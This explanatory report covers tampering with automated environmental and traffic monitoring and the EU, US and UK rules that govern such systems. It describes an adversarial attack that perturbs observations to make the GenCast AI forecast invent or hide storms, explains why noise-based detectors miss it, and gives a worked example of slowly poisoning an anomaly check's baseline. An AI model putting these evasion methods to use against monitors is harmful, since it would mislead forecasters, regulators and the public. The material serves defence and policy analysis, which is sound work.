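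The State Council of China's *生态环境监测条例* (2025), a regulation on environmental monitoring in force since 1 January 2026, sets out the detailed duties. Officials may not falsify public data, tell others to do so, or hint that they should. The ban on telling or hinting seems aimed at directors who leave the method to their staff. Officials also may not retaliate against anyone who refuses to falsify data.

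Companies that monitor their own emissions must install video cameras at the main measuring points, connect them to the regulator's network, and keep raw records for at least five years. The regulation forbids them, among other things, from falsely marking the status of an instrument or production line. This matters for automated systems because software often drops readings marked "maintenance".

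A company that falsifies data faces a fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan (up to about $140,000), and the managers responsible are fined separately. A monitoring contractor can be fined up to 2 million yuan and lose its licence, and its staff can be barred from the trade for five years, ten years or life. Officials who falsify public data are disciplined and publicly named, or prosecuted if the act is a crime. The video rule covers companies' own monitoring, and the regulation has no equivalent for public stations like the one on the university roof.

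These rules are too new to judge by their results. In September 2026 the environment minister, Huang Runqiu, said fraud by monitoring agencies remained a serious problem, and his ministry announced a new campaign. It starts by having the agencies inspect themselves and list their problems, with spot checks to find any they leave out.

### Two warm evenings at a Paris airport

Online betting gives some people a financial reason to falsify weather readings. Polymarket, a betting website, lets people bet on each day's temperature at Charles de Gaulle airport, as measured by a station run by Météo-France, the national weather service. NDTV Profit's *Polymarket Trader Wins $37,000 After Unusual Paris Temperature Spike* reports that the station's reading passed 21°C on 6 April 2026. On 15 April it jumped to nearly 22°C after staying around 18°C for most of the day. Both times it soon returned to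 normal, and no nearby station recorded a similar spike.

Minutes before the second spike, one trader had bet heavily that the day's high would not be 18°C. *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (Allyn, 2026) reports that the police opened an investigation after Météo-France complained of suspected tampering or an intrusion into its reporting system. Reports of the winnings vary, with The Daily Beast's *Odd Weather Forecast Investigated After Polymarket Spike* giving $21,000 for one account and NDTV Profit giving about $37,000. The timing of the bet suggests tampering, but it does not prove that anyone touched the sensor.

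The bets were settled on the daily high, which made the attack easy, if it was one. A false reading 4°C too high that lasts ten minutes can set the high for the whole day, but it raises the day's average by only $4 \times 10/1{,}440 \approx 0.03$°C. Agencies that trigger a warning whenever one reading crosses a threshold have the same weakness, and they can reduce it by requiring readings to stay past the threshold for some time.

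Flight crews and controllers also rely on the airport's sensors for the air temperature. Betting on weather is growing quickly. Gil (2026), in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*, reports that weather and climate bets on Kalshi, a rival site, are on pace for $1.1 billion a year. Kalshi will settle some of them with data from The Weather Company, which should make tampering harder, but only if each figure draws on several stations.

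### False observations in AI weather forecasting

Changing one thermometer's reading hardly affects a weather forecast, because forecasters combine it with millions of other measurements. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) studied what an attacker could do with a very small influence over all of these measurements.

The target was GenCast, an AI weather model from Google. It starts from two snapshots of the atmosphere 12 hours apart, each a global grid of 65,160 points with more than five million values. Forecasters build these grids by data assimilation, blending observations from satellites, ground stations, balloons, ships and aircraft with their previous short-range forecast. Satellites supply about 90% of the data.

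Imgrund and colleagues added small errors across both snapshots, using the model's gradients to find the errors that would push the forecast for one place, two days later, towards extreme weather. The errors had to average zero for each variable, and the team capped the added noise at 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error, which is the normal gap between the short-range forecast and the blended grid. They chose the cap to represent less than the influence of one of the roughly one hundred satellites in use. In their abstract, they describe this as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements. In the experiments, though, the cap limits how much noise the attacker adds to the whole grid, not how many readings are altered.

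The tests covered 100 cities on random dates in 2022, and "extreme" meant the top 1% of values for that location. On average, noise of about 0.08% was enough to produce a false forecast of extreme wind or heat, and less than 0.05% was enough for rain. At the full 0.25%, the attack raised forecast wind speed by 30.7 metres per second, temperature by 24.6°C or 12-hour rainfall by 221 mm.

The attack could also hide real events. With altered observations from two and a half days earlier, the model forecast that Cyclone Amphan (2020) would rain itself out over the sea and that Hurricane Katrina (2005) would miss New Orleans. The third case was less convincing because the attack replaced the European heat wave of 2006 with forecast temperatures of 5 to 10°C around the North Sea, which a duty forecaster would probably question.

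Imgrund and colleagues assume an attacker with considerable access, and they have states in mind rather than ordinary criminals. The attacker knows the model completely, which is realistic for now because the developers of most leading models publish them. She also controls a polar-orbiting satellite's data, through sabotage, a breach at a ground station, or employment by the country that operates the satellite.

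It is less clear whether the attack would work in practice. The experiments altered the finished grid, but a satellite operator can alter only raw readings before assimilation, which might blur finely tuned changes. The operator would also have to estimate the grid in advance, since the forecasting centre completes it only after the data arrive, and keep the attack going as new forecasts replace old ones. Imgrund and colleagues consider their noise limit cautious enough to allow for the difference. They add that models now in development, which read raw observations directly, would remove the assimilation step.

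Secrecy would help more here than at the Cologne junction, where an attacker who knew nothing could report the longest possible queue. Here the attacker needs an exact pattern. If she had to find it by trial and error against a model that issues a forecast every 12 hours, 1,000 attempts would take about 500 days.

Weather centres already reject observations that clash with earlier or nearby ones, or that lie too far from the expected value. These checks are meant to catch broken instruments, and they miss changes much smaller than natural noise. Imgrund and colleagues gave the defender an ideal test, which assumes that the normal amount of noise is constant and exactly known. The test checked for an increase in total noise, and it caught about 3% of the wind and temperature attacks and 0.2% of the rain attacks.

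The reason is that independent errors add up as squares. If the natural noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the attacker adds noise of size $\epsilon$, the total is

$$\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon^2}.$$

Added noise a tenth as large as the natural noise raises the total noise by only 0.5%, so a test that measures only the amount of noise may miss it. The attacker's noise has a structure because she chose it to affect one place, and a test for that structure might do better.

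Running a conventional physics model alongside the AI at all times, as the European centre does, covers both invented and hidden storms. If a centre ran the physics model only when the AI forecast something extreme, a hidden storm would never trigger the second run. Imgrund and colleagues call running both models inadequate in the long term, because the AI often spots extremes earlier and a disagreement therefore doesn't prove an attack. They recommend delaying large-scale use unless the data sources can be fully trusted. That seems too strong for a centre with human forecasters, who don't need proof of an attack to look again at a storm that only one model shows. It is unclear whether errors tuned to the AI model would also mislead the physics model, which starts from the same observations.

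### Satellite images of forests, methane and fires

Someone who wants to hide a gas leak or an illegal clearing can plan around a satellite more easily than they can attack its data. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, which can detect large methane plumes, pass over a given place every few days at about the same time of morning. Their timetable is published, so a company could vent a pipeline in the afternoon to avoid detection.

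There is good evidence that polluters adjust their emissions to monitoring schedules. Many American air monitors used to run only one day in six. Zou (2021) used satellite data in *Unwatched Pollution* to show that the air in areas with these monitors was dirtier on the days when they were off.

Landholders may also evade satellite monitoring by keeping clearings too small to detect. Brazil's first satellite alert system for the Amazon could not reliably detect clearings smaller than about 25 hectares, and clearings became smaller in the years after it started. Some researchers see this as evasion, though a growing share of small farms would produce the same pattern. Sharper images would show smaller clearings, and less predictable satellite passes would make it harder to time gas releases to avoid detection.

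Most studies of attacks on the detection software itself have involved objects other than forests, methane or fires. Du and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, placed printed patterns on and around cars and made a detector much worse at finding them from above. Such an attack would be much harder on forests, because each pixel in the free satellite images used to map them is 10 to 30 metres across, so a pattern several pixels wide would be as big as a sports field. Methane detection relies on measuring infrared light that the gas has absorbed, which a printed sheet cannot restore. These studies therefore give little basis for estimating how often someone could deliberately fool a forest, methane or fire detector.

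A forged image file is a more practical threat. In *Deep fake geography?*, Zhao and colleagues (2021) generated satellite images that made a neighbourhood in Tacoma, Washington, look like Seattle or Beijing. They also trained software to recognise such fakes, but it may do badly on images from an unfamiliar generator, as morph detectors do. An agency can avoid most of the problem by downloading images from the space agency's archive instead of accepting them from a company or a news report, and by comparing them with a second satellite's images of the same place.

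### Software in place of a chimney monitor

American regulators allow some plants to calculate their emissions instead of measuring them. A predictive emission monitoring system uses a model to estimate how much of a pollutant, such as nitrogen oxide, is leaving the chimney, based on readings the plant already collects, such as fuel flow, temperature and pressure. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Performance Specification 16* (2017) sets the rules for systems installed after April 2009.

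The owner first defines an operating envelope, the range of values for each input within which the model is valid. Estimates made when an input is outside its range do not count towards compliance. A system normally needs at least three inputs. The owner must check at least daily that every sensor is working, for instance by comparing sensors with each other.

Then comes the comparison with real measurements. Where the software has to show continuous compliance with a limit, the owner takes at least 27 chimney measurements with an approved reference method, nine each at low, medium and high load. The relative accuracy at each load is

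$$RA = \frac{|\bar d| + |cc|}{\overline{RM}}, \qquad cc = t\,\frac{S_d}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference between the software and the reference method, $S_d$ is the scatter of those differences, $n$ is the number of runs, $\overline{RM}$ is the average reference measurement and $t$ is a value from a statistical table, 2.306 for nine runs. Suppose the software is off by 4 parts per million on average, with a scatter of 6, and the reference average is 120. Then $cc = 2.306 \times 6/3 \approx 4.6$ and $RA = 8.6/120 \approx 7\%$. The limit at this concentration is 10%, so the system passes. The scatter is part of the formula so that a model can't pass merely because its large errors happen to cancel out.

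After that, the owner makes at least three half-hour comparisons in most quarters and a nine-run test once a year. The owner of a plant with a clean record may cut the quarterly checks to one in the middle of the year.

These checks are good at finding accidental faults, such as a failed sensor or a model that no longer fits an ageing turbine. They should also catch an operator who trained the model on data that made the plant's emissions look low, because the certification compares the model with the gas in the chimney. They are much weaker against an operator who behaves well only on test days, because the plant's owner arranges the tests and knows when they will happen. At the minimum, the comparisons take under eight hours a year (4.5 for the quarterly audits and about 3 for the yearly test), which is less than 0.1% of the year for a plant that never stops. Volkswagen cheated in a similar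 way until 2015, with software that recognised a laboratory test and ran the cars' emission controls fully only during the test.

Between tests, the evidence comes from the operator's own sensors and a daily check that the operator also runs. A single false input may conflict with the others, but several false inputs would probably pass if they agreed with each other and stayed inside the envelope. Switching off pollution controls would probably also go undetected if their state is not an input to the model. The specification requires recertification after changes that could significantly affect emissions, but it relies on the operator to report them.

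Performance Specification 16 covers defective sensors but not dishonest operators, so prosecutors have to rely on the Clean Air Act, which makes tampering with a required monitoring device a crime. Regulators could partly close this gap by choosing the test days themselves and bringing their own analyser.

### Comparing a station with its neighbours

Beijing caught the Xi'an officials because their stations' readings differed from those of other stations nearby. A simple version of this check compares each station's reading with the median, or middle value, of its neighbours' readings and flags the station if the difference is too large.

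Suppose station A has three neighbours, and the legal limit for a day's average is 35 micrograms. Without tampering, A differs from the median by about 3 on a typical day. The agency flags a gap of more than 20, because a tighter rule would send out a technician for every nearby bonfire. The readings below are invented.

| Day | Neighbours | Median | True value at A | A reports | Gap | Flagged? |
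|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest day | 40, 42, 45 | 42 | 42 | 42 | 0 | No |
| Cotton in the inlet | 61, 64, 70 | 64 | 64 | 15 | −49 | Yes |
| Slow drift, day 10 | 47, 50, 52 | 50 | 50 | 45 | −5 | No |
| Slow drift, day 20 | 38, 41, 43 | 41 | 41 | 31 | −10 | No |

In the last two rows, a more patient official lowers A's reading by a further 0.5 each day. By day 20 he has turned an illegal 41 into a legal 31, and the check has not flagged anything. If he stops there, the check will probably never flag the tampering.

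Averaging over a longer period reveals steady tampering that a loose daily limit misses. Without tampering, the gaps between reported and expected readings are sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so over 30 days they mostly cancel. If a typical daily gap is 3, the 30-day average is typically off by about $3/\sqrt{30} \approx 0.5$. A steady gap of −10 is about 18 times that. The agency can keep the loose daily limit to catch sudden faults and add a strict limit on the monthly average.

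Many automated checks update their idea of what is normal, however, because a new road or a growing tree can change a site permanently. Suppose the software expects A's gap to match its average over the previous 30 days. With a drift of $k$ a day and a window of $w$ days, today's gap differs from the expected one by

$$\frac{k(w+1)}{2} = \frac{0.5 \times 31}{2} = 7.75,$$

and that number stays the same however long the drift goes on. After 60 days the station reads 30 too low, and the software still sees a difference of less than 8. The official has in effect poisoned the baseline. The agency should therefore fix the baseline during a period it trusts, and change it only after someone has visited the site with another instrument.

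As with the three river gauges, someone who controls two of the three neighbours decides the result, so it helps if different authorities run them. A factory chimney usually has no neighbour to compare it with.

### Records and measurements the operator cannot rewrite

A lock, a password, cameras and an outside contractor did not protect the Chang'an station. The official obtained the key and password during the move, and his staff could delete the footage. Numbered seals and a custody record work better if a copy of the record is sent off site immediately. The record lists who opened the cabinet and when, which seals they broke and attached, and which filter they changed. An auditor can then compare it with the data. A reading that more than doubles within an hour, on a day with no recorded visit, is worth investigating even if the cameras show nothing.

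The strongest check is an unannounced comparison with an independent reference instrument. An inspector sets up the instrument next to the station for a few days and compares the readings, which would reveal both the cotton and the slow drift. To catch a city that washes the street beside the monitor, the inspector has to put the reference instrument a few streets away.

When there are no nearby sensors to compare with a plant's own monitor, physics and chemistry can provide a check. Suppose a power station burns 100 tonnes of coal a day containing 1% sulphur. The tonne of sulphur in the coal produces about two tonnes of sulphur dioxide, since oxygen doubles the weight. The station reports emissions of 0.2 tonnes and says that its scrubber removes the other 1.8. A limestone scrubber needs about 2.8 tonnes of limestone to do that (1.8 × 100/64, the ratio of the molecular weights). If the delivery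 notes show almost no limestone, the scrubber has not been running, even if the chimney monitor shows low emissions. To hide this, the operator would have to falsify the supplier's invoices as well as the sensor readings.

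## Which systems the rules cover

Reference instruments, off-site records and unannounced inspections cost money, and an agency is more likely to pay for them if the law requires it to. The main AI rules impose duties only on certain categories of system, which the EU calls "high-risk" and the US federal government calls "high-impact". The UK has no single equivalent. An agency therefore has to classify its system before it can know what it must do, which is hard for several of the systems described so far.

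### High-risk in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a system can become high-risk in two ways. It can be a safety component of a regulated product that needs an outside assessment before sale, such as a lift. Or its intended use can appear in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas. Traffic, police and environment agencies mostly need Annex III, where these entries matter most:

- remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing them with a database
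- safety components in the management and operation of road traffic
- tools that classify emergency calls or set priorities for sending out police, fire crews and ambulances
- five police uses, which cover lie detection, checking evidence, profiling people, and judging someone's risk of offending or of becoming a victim.

A provider can exempt a system on the list if it only does a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, looks for deviations from past human decisions, or does preparatory work for a human assessment. The provider makes that judgement itself and has to document it. A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption.

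The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains how the Commission interprets these entries and gives many examples. The Commission published the draft on 19 May, and it still appears to be the latest text. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. The draft is not binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, though national regulators will probably follow the guidelines.

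### High-impact in US federal agencies

The White House Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), governs AI in federal agencies. It classes AI as high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including civil rights, privacy, health and safety, critical infrastructure and public safety.

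The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including the safety-critical functions of traffic control systems. The law enforcement uses on the list include forecasting crime, identifying suspects, tracking private vehicles over time, biometric identification and detecting weapons. An official who thinks a listed use falls outside the definition must tell the agency's chief AI officer in writing.

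Human oversight does not take a system out of either category. The EU classifies a system by the purpose its provider intended, and the American memorandum applies its label with or without oversight. But the words "principal basis" give American agencies more discretion, because an agency can argue that its forecaster or officer relied mainly on something else. An EU provider has to classify a product before selling it, whereas two American agencies could buy the same product and classify it differently.

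### The nearest UK equivalents

The UK has no general AI statute, and its closest equivalents are narrower tests in separate rules. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a government policy, requires central government departments and some of the public bodies attached to them to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences a decision with public effect or deals directly with the public. Police forces and councils may use the standard voluntarily.

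Data protection law, as amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, requires safeguards for significant decisions about a person that involve no meaningful human judgement. These safeguards would usually not apply to a plate reader if an officer checks its alerts, or to a traffic signal, because it makes no decision about an identified person. Police and councils in England and Wales must have regard to the Surveillance Camera Code, which covers number plate readers as well as ordinary cameras.

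The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 deal with attacks more directly, because they require operators of essential services to manage security risks. They cover a road authority only if its roads carry more than 50 billion vehicle miles a year. No city comes near that figure, so the regulations do not cover city traffic signals.

### Why ease of manipulation does not count

Neither the EU nor the American definition depends on how easily someone could fool the system. Two signal controllers with the same purpose get the same classification, even if one reads a wired loop and the other accepts unverified radio messages. The European Commission treats intended purpose as the only test of whether a system is on the list. The Office of Management and Budget names "adversarial evasion or manipulation" among the factors that can create risk, but not in the definition or the list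 of presumed uses. In the EU, Article 15 of the Act requires resistance to attack only after a system has qualified as high-risk for other reasons.

Some of the easiest systems to attack therefore fall outside the European rules. A morphed photograph can defeat an automated passport gate, but the Commission's draft does not count the gate as a remote biometric identification system, because it only confirms that travellers are who they claim to be. The police entries also leave out software that predicts where burglaries will happen, because it assesses places rather than people. A few false records in that software can distort patrols for years. The American memorandum, by contrast, presumes that crime forecasting is high-impact.

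There is a decent case for leaving attacks out of the definition of a high-risk system. How easily a system can be fooled changes with every software update and new attack, while the consequences of a wrong output are more stable and easier to judge before sale. Vendors would also have a reason not to look for weaknesses if weakness made a system high-risk.

The draft sometimes considers only what happens when a system stops. It treats a traffic analytics platform as outside the category partly because "traffic systems can function without it". That is a good argument if the platform breaks down, but a weaker one if it keeps running and gives engineers false data, because they will go on using it.

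Defensive software gets even less attention. A component that serves only cybersecurity is not a safety component, and the draft also excludes components designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties. A program that only catches false vehicle reports would seem to fall under both exclusions. However, the draft does include programs that supervise a system with a safety function, so a regulator could argue that this one is covered. The draft does not resolve this conflict.

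### When the EU duties start

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed them a week before that date. Systems on the Annex III list now have until 2 December 2027, and those that are high-risk because of product law have until 2 August 2028. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Since February 2025, the Act has banned most live face recognition by police in public places and the prediction of a person's crimes from profiling alone.

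Systems already in use follow a separate rule, Article 111(2). The official text gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply, but HumanXAI (2026), a website on AI regulation, gives the deadline as 31 December 2030. That date probably comes from Article 111(1), which concerns large EU databases for borders and policing. Older summaries also have the wrong cutoff date for systems that count as already in use. An unofficial copy of the original *Article 111, EU AI Act* covers systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026, while the amended article refers to the new start date of the high-risk duties.

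For a system on the Annex III list, the amended rule works like this:

| Situation | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| First unit of the type sold or put into service on or after 2 December 2027 | From the start |
| First unit earlier, design unchanged, intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| First unit earlier, design changed significantly after 2 December 2027 | When the change is made |
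| First unit earlier, design unchanged, intended only for private users | No date |

The grace period applies to a type and model, not to individual units. If a vendor sells one unit of a signal controller in November 2027, a city can buy the same model in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply. The postponement delayed the start of the grace period but not its end, which shortened it from four years to two years and eight months.

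The regulation does not define a "significant" design change, so it is unclear whether retraining a model on new data counts. If rebuilding an old controller to resist false reports counts, an agency that does so would face the full duties sooner than one that leaves its system alone. The August 2030 deadline also refers to systems intended for "public authorities", so a private company that runs a city's signals under contract could argue that the deadline does not apply to its system.

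### Six systems under three regimes

The table applies the categories to six systems. The American column assumes that a federal agency is the user, which is often untrue.

| System | EU AI Act, on the Commission's draft reading | US memorandum M-25-21 | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal controller that only optimises green time | Doubtful; probably high-risk if it changes the lights itself and a designated critical entity uses it | Doubtful; depends on whether the function is safety-critical | No category |
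| Plate reader checking a hotlist | Not biometric identification; doubtful if police also profile drivers | High-impact if it tracks cars over time; doubtful for a single alert | Surveillance Camera Code |
| Face matching on recorded video | High-risk | High-impact | Surveillance Camera Code |
| Gunshot detector | Doubtful; probably high-risk if it dispatches police | High-impact | No category |
| Flood-warning model | Probably not high-risk | Probably high-impact | Probably needs a published record, if a national body runs it |
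| Pollution forecast that triggers a driving ban | Probably not high-risk | Probably high-impact | Doubtful; a record, if a national body runs it |

Face matching is the only kind of system that the rules clearly cover in both the EU and the United States. The European Commission gives the example of identifying a burglary suspect from a private security camera's footage. The rules apply even though the camera is on private land and the search happens after the crime.

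The signal controller is the hardest case. Since July the Act has defined a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or would endanger people or property if it failed or malfunctioned. A component fulfils a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The European Union added in the preamble that performance optimisation and service efficiency are not safety functions. A vendor whose controller only shortens queues can therefore say that it has no safety function, and the provider defines the purpose.

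The Commission's draft lists a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk, along with one that communicates with drivers and gives some of them priority. The harms it lists for the second system include gridlock and blocked ambulances. A platform that only analyses traffic flow is not high-risk because it does not change the lights itself. On this reading, a controller that sets the green times is high-risk whatever the vendor calls it, and one that suggests timings to an engineer is not.

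Under the draft, readers should also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. The conflict monitor would be a weak argument for a vendor to make here, since it does nothing about a false queue. The draft is also inconsistent about safety components. It lists a live translation tool for transport staff as one, which is hard to reconcile with the July preamble's exclusion of user assistance.

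On the Commission's reading, even a controller with an obvious safety function is high-risk only if its user is a critical entity, meaning an organisation that a member state has designated under a 2022 directive on the resilience of essential services. Member states had until 17 July 2026 to choose these entities. A smaller city could run the same controller as the capital and have none of the duties. The underlying rules also exclude traffic management where it is not an essential part of a public body's general activity, which might leave out some town halls. A designated entity does not have to tell its vendor about its status, so an outsider may be unable to find out whether a city's signals are covered.

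A court might not accept this condition. Annex III refers to "critical digital infrastructure, road traffic", where "critical" could apply only to the digital infrastructure. The Commission relies on the entry's heading, "critical infrastructure", and on the Act's definition of that term.

The draft states explicitly that a plate reader that locates a car by its plate, shape, make or colour does not identify anyone biometrically, even if the police are looking for the driver. The entry on profiling may still apply if software uses stored sightings to work out a driver's habits or associates. If a police force adds face matching to its plate readers, the combination would probably be high-risk, because the draft treats linked systems that together serve a listed purpose as one system.

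The American memorandum presumes that tracking private vehicles over time is high-impact, so a federal agency's repeated searches of a national license plate database would qualify. The federal drug agent who searched Flock's data through a local detective's login was arguably using AI for a federal agency, so the memorandum would apply. But the agency could not manage that use unless it knew about it.

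The EU's police entries do not cover gunshot detectors, because the detectors identify sounds and do not assess people. The emergency entry may cover them, because it includes tools used to dispatch first responders, and a gunshot alert is meant to send a patrol. A vendor whose staff listen to each sound first could claim that the software only prepares a human assessment, but that claim is weaker if the staff have only the same recording to judge from. Coverage is much clearer for a federal agency, because detecting weapons or violent activity in law enforcement is on the list of uses presumed to be covered.

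A flood model's classification depends on how the agency uses its forecast. The draft places software that helps decide where to position firefighters or flood barriers in advance under the emergency entry, but exempts it because analysts and a commander evaluate its output. A model that forecasts the river level for a duty forecaster seems even further from the list. If water-level data feed directly into the control of a lock to protect a road from flooding, the draft counts the system as a road traffic safety component.

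Flood warning is also the service where the American memorandum matters most, because a federal agency, the National Weather Service, forecasts the country's rivers and issues warnings. A warning clearly affects health and safety, but it is unclear whether the AI's output is a principal basis for it when a forecaster also has gauges and a physics model.

Whether the rules cover a pollution forecast that triggers driving bans depends on their exact wording. The Commission reads the road traffic entry as covering systems that protect the physical integrity of the road network, and smog does not damage a road. Otherwise, the forecast might seem to fit the new definition of a safety function, because a driving ban protects health and controls traffic. In the United States, the forecast is not on the presumed list, but a ban that binds thousands of drivers would meet the general definition. That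 case is mostly hypothetical, since federal agencies don't issue city driving bans.

### Exclusions, waivers and pilots

A system can fit a category without all the duties applying. The EU Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to the amended text marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026). Because the exemption covers only exclusive use, a listed system shared by a police force and an intelligence service remains high-risk, although the intelligence service has none of a deployer's duties. In an urgent public security case, the Act also lets police start using a system before the usual assessment, if they request authorisation without delay.

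The American exclusions are wider. The Office of Management and Budget leaves out AI that is part of a national security system, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow the minimum practices for high-impact AI. Other agencies had until April 2026 to adopt these practices or stop using any high-impact system that did not meet them. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report a waiver to the budget office within 30 days, renew it every year, and publish a summary where the law allows.

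Pilot projects are also exempt if they are small, short and approved by the chief AI officer. People should be able to opt out "when possible", but on a public road they usually can't. A pilot may also be the easiest version of a system to manipulate, because its staff don't yet know what normal readings look like.

Federal agencies must follow the memorandum, but it gives the public no legal rights. If federal officers wrongly stop a driver, the driver cannot sue the agency for skipping its impact assessment.

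### Cities and states in the United States

The memorandum applies only to federal agencies, but cities, counties and states run most American traffic signals and police forces. It also expressly excludes the District of Columbia government, so it doesn't cover the capital's police or signals. Every American signal and plate reader in the earlier sections belonged to a state or local body or a private customer, although there were federal searches of Flock's data.

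Federal money could in principle close part of this gap, since the Department of Transportation pays for a large share of road equipment, but the department's new AI policy does not do so. U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) covers AI that the department's own staff use on its own systems, and excludes products that regulated companies or recipients of its funding use or develop. The policy would not apply, for example, to an AI signal system that a city bought with a federal grant. The department's contracting chiefs must ensure that AI is "appropriate" in financial assistance agreements, but the policy does not define the term.

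The policy's date is uncertain because the published copy has a header date of 26 August 2026 but an effective date of "JULY XX, 2026". The policy repeats the budget office's definition of high-impact AI and adds airports as an example of strategic assets. Offices within the department can ask for a waiver for a "compelling business reason", a looser test than the budget office's, though a waiver could not release them from the memorandum. Offices have six months to list the AI they already use.

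State law fills some of the gap, mostly in policing:

- California has since 2016 required operators of plate readers to protect their data against unauthorised access and modification. This is one of the few state rules that bears directly on altered records.
- Virginia has since July 2025 limited police plate readers to listed purposes and 21 days of storage in most cases.
- Washington State has since 2021 required state and local agencies to publish a report before they use face recognition, and to have a person review decisions with legal effects.
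- Maryland has since October 2024 barred police from relying on a face match alone to justify an arrest.
- Texas passed a law in 2025 that covers AI in both state agencies and local governments. Its strictest category concerns decisions about access to government services, so signals and patrol alerts probably fall outside it.

Legislators wrote most of these laws to protect privacy and prevent wrongful arrests. None requires cities to test whether someone could fool their traffic signals or air monitors. Police may have strict duties when they use face matching in one state and hardly any in the next.

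Federal politicians have also tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year freeze on enforcing them. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, in which he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to draft a federal law that would replace many of them. The Transportation Department lists the order among the references for its own policy.

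An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Only Congress or a court can override one. This order also told the drafters not to override state laws on a state government's own purchase and use of AI. Rules that a state sets for its own highway department or state police are therefore among the least exposed to the federal campaign. It is less clear whether the exception would protect rules for cities and counties, which own many of the signals and cameras, because the order refers only to state governments.

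## Assurance that a system resists manipulation

Assurance is checkable evidence that a system meets a stated requirement under stated conditions. A checkable claim names the software version, the attacker and a limit. For example, it might state that the average wait at this junction stays under eight seconds with up to ten falsely reported cars per lane on one approach. "Our signals resist false reports" is too vague to check. The main legal texts require resistance in general terms and leave providers and agencies to write the specific claim.

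### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems and binds the provider. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The fifth paragraph deals with attackers: the system must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for five things:

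- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which corrupts a pre-trained component that the developer builds on
- adversarial examples, or model evasion
- confidentiality attacks, which extract secrets such as training data or the model's parameters
- model flaws, which the Act does not define.

The list does not include false data injection. When a driver with a valid certificate reports a false position, the model processes the message correctly and nobody has tampered with its training. The general duty might still apply if a court accepts that relying on an unchecked report is a vulnerability of the system.

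The words "unauthorised third parties" leave a wider gap because they don't cover insiders, such as a city bureau that blocks its own air sampler or a power station that feeds false readings to its own emissions software. An agency using a high-risk system must ensure that input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative, but the Act doesn't require it to check that they are genuine.

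The Act also does not require the provider to attack its own system. Under Article 9, the provider tests against metrics and thresholds that it set beforehand, so a system can pass easily if the provider chose a weak metric.

### Standards that would supply the detail

Providers usually show that they meet an EU product law by following a harmonised standard. JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's research service, explains that after the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a system built to it complies. A document that contains only guidance and recommendations cannot create this presumption.

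The candidate standard on attacks against AI is CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft from Europe's main standards bodies known as prEN 18282. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards institute's catalogue entry, lists the draft's publication date as 15 May 2026 and the end of the public enquiry as 15 July. According to its cover, the draft may change without notice.

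On 19 October the Commission announced the reference to EN 18286, the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). EN 18286 covers quality management, and Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that following it creates a presumption of conformity only with Article 17. A provider could therefore have legally recognised quality procedures but no recognised way of showing that its plate reader withstands attack. Waiting for a standard on resistance to attack is risky because, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out, the start dates for high-risk systems do not depend on it.

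The draft sets out measures against poisoning, evasion and confidentiality attacks under each of the Act's five verbs. Its chapter on testing covers the events that should trigger a test, how much testers should assume an attacker knows, red-team exercises (in which testers play the attacker) and the criteria for passing. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may substitute other measures, provided it justifies this in its documentation. The draft does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks, which limits what a buyer can infer from compliance.

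The draft's definitions affect what a test would include. An adversarial example involves "a small perturbation" of a normal input, and neither tape over a number plate nor a report of the longest possible queue is small. A tester who used only this definition would miss the easiest attacks on public systems. The draft's term "model evasion" is broader and would cover the tape. Its definition of data poisoning includes data that the system reads while running, so it may cover false vehicle reports. Like Article 15, the draft deals with attacks by outsiders, and it leaves conventional security, such as the passwords on a roadside cabinet, to other standards.

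Few outsiders can follow these choices as the committees make them. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho has pressed the Commission on the bodies that write the standards. The German institute charges at least €149.80 for a copy of the draft.

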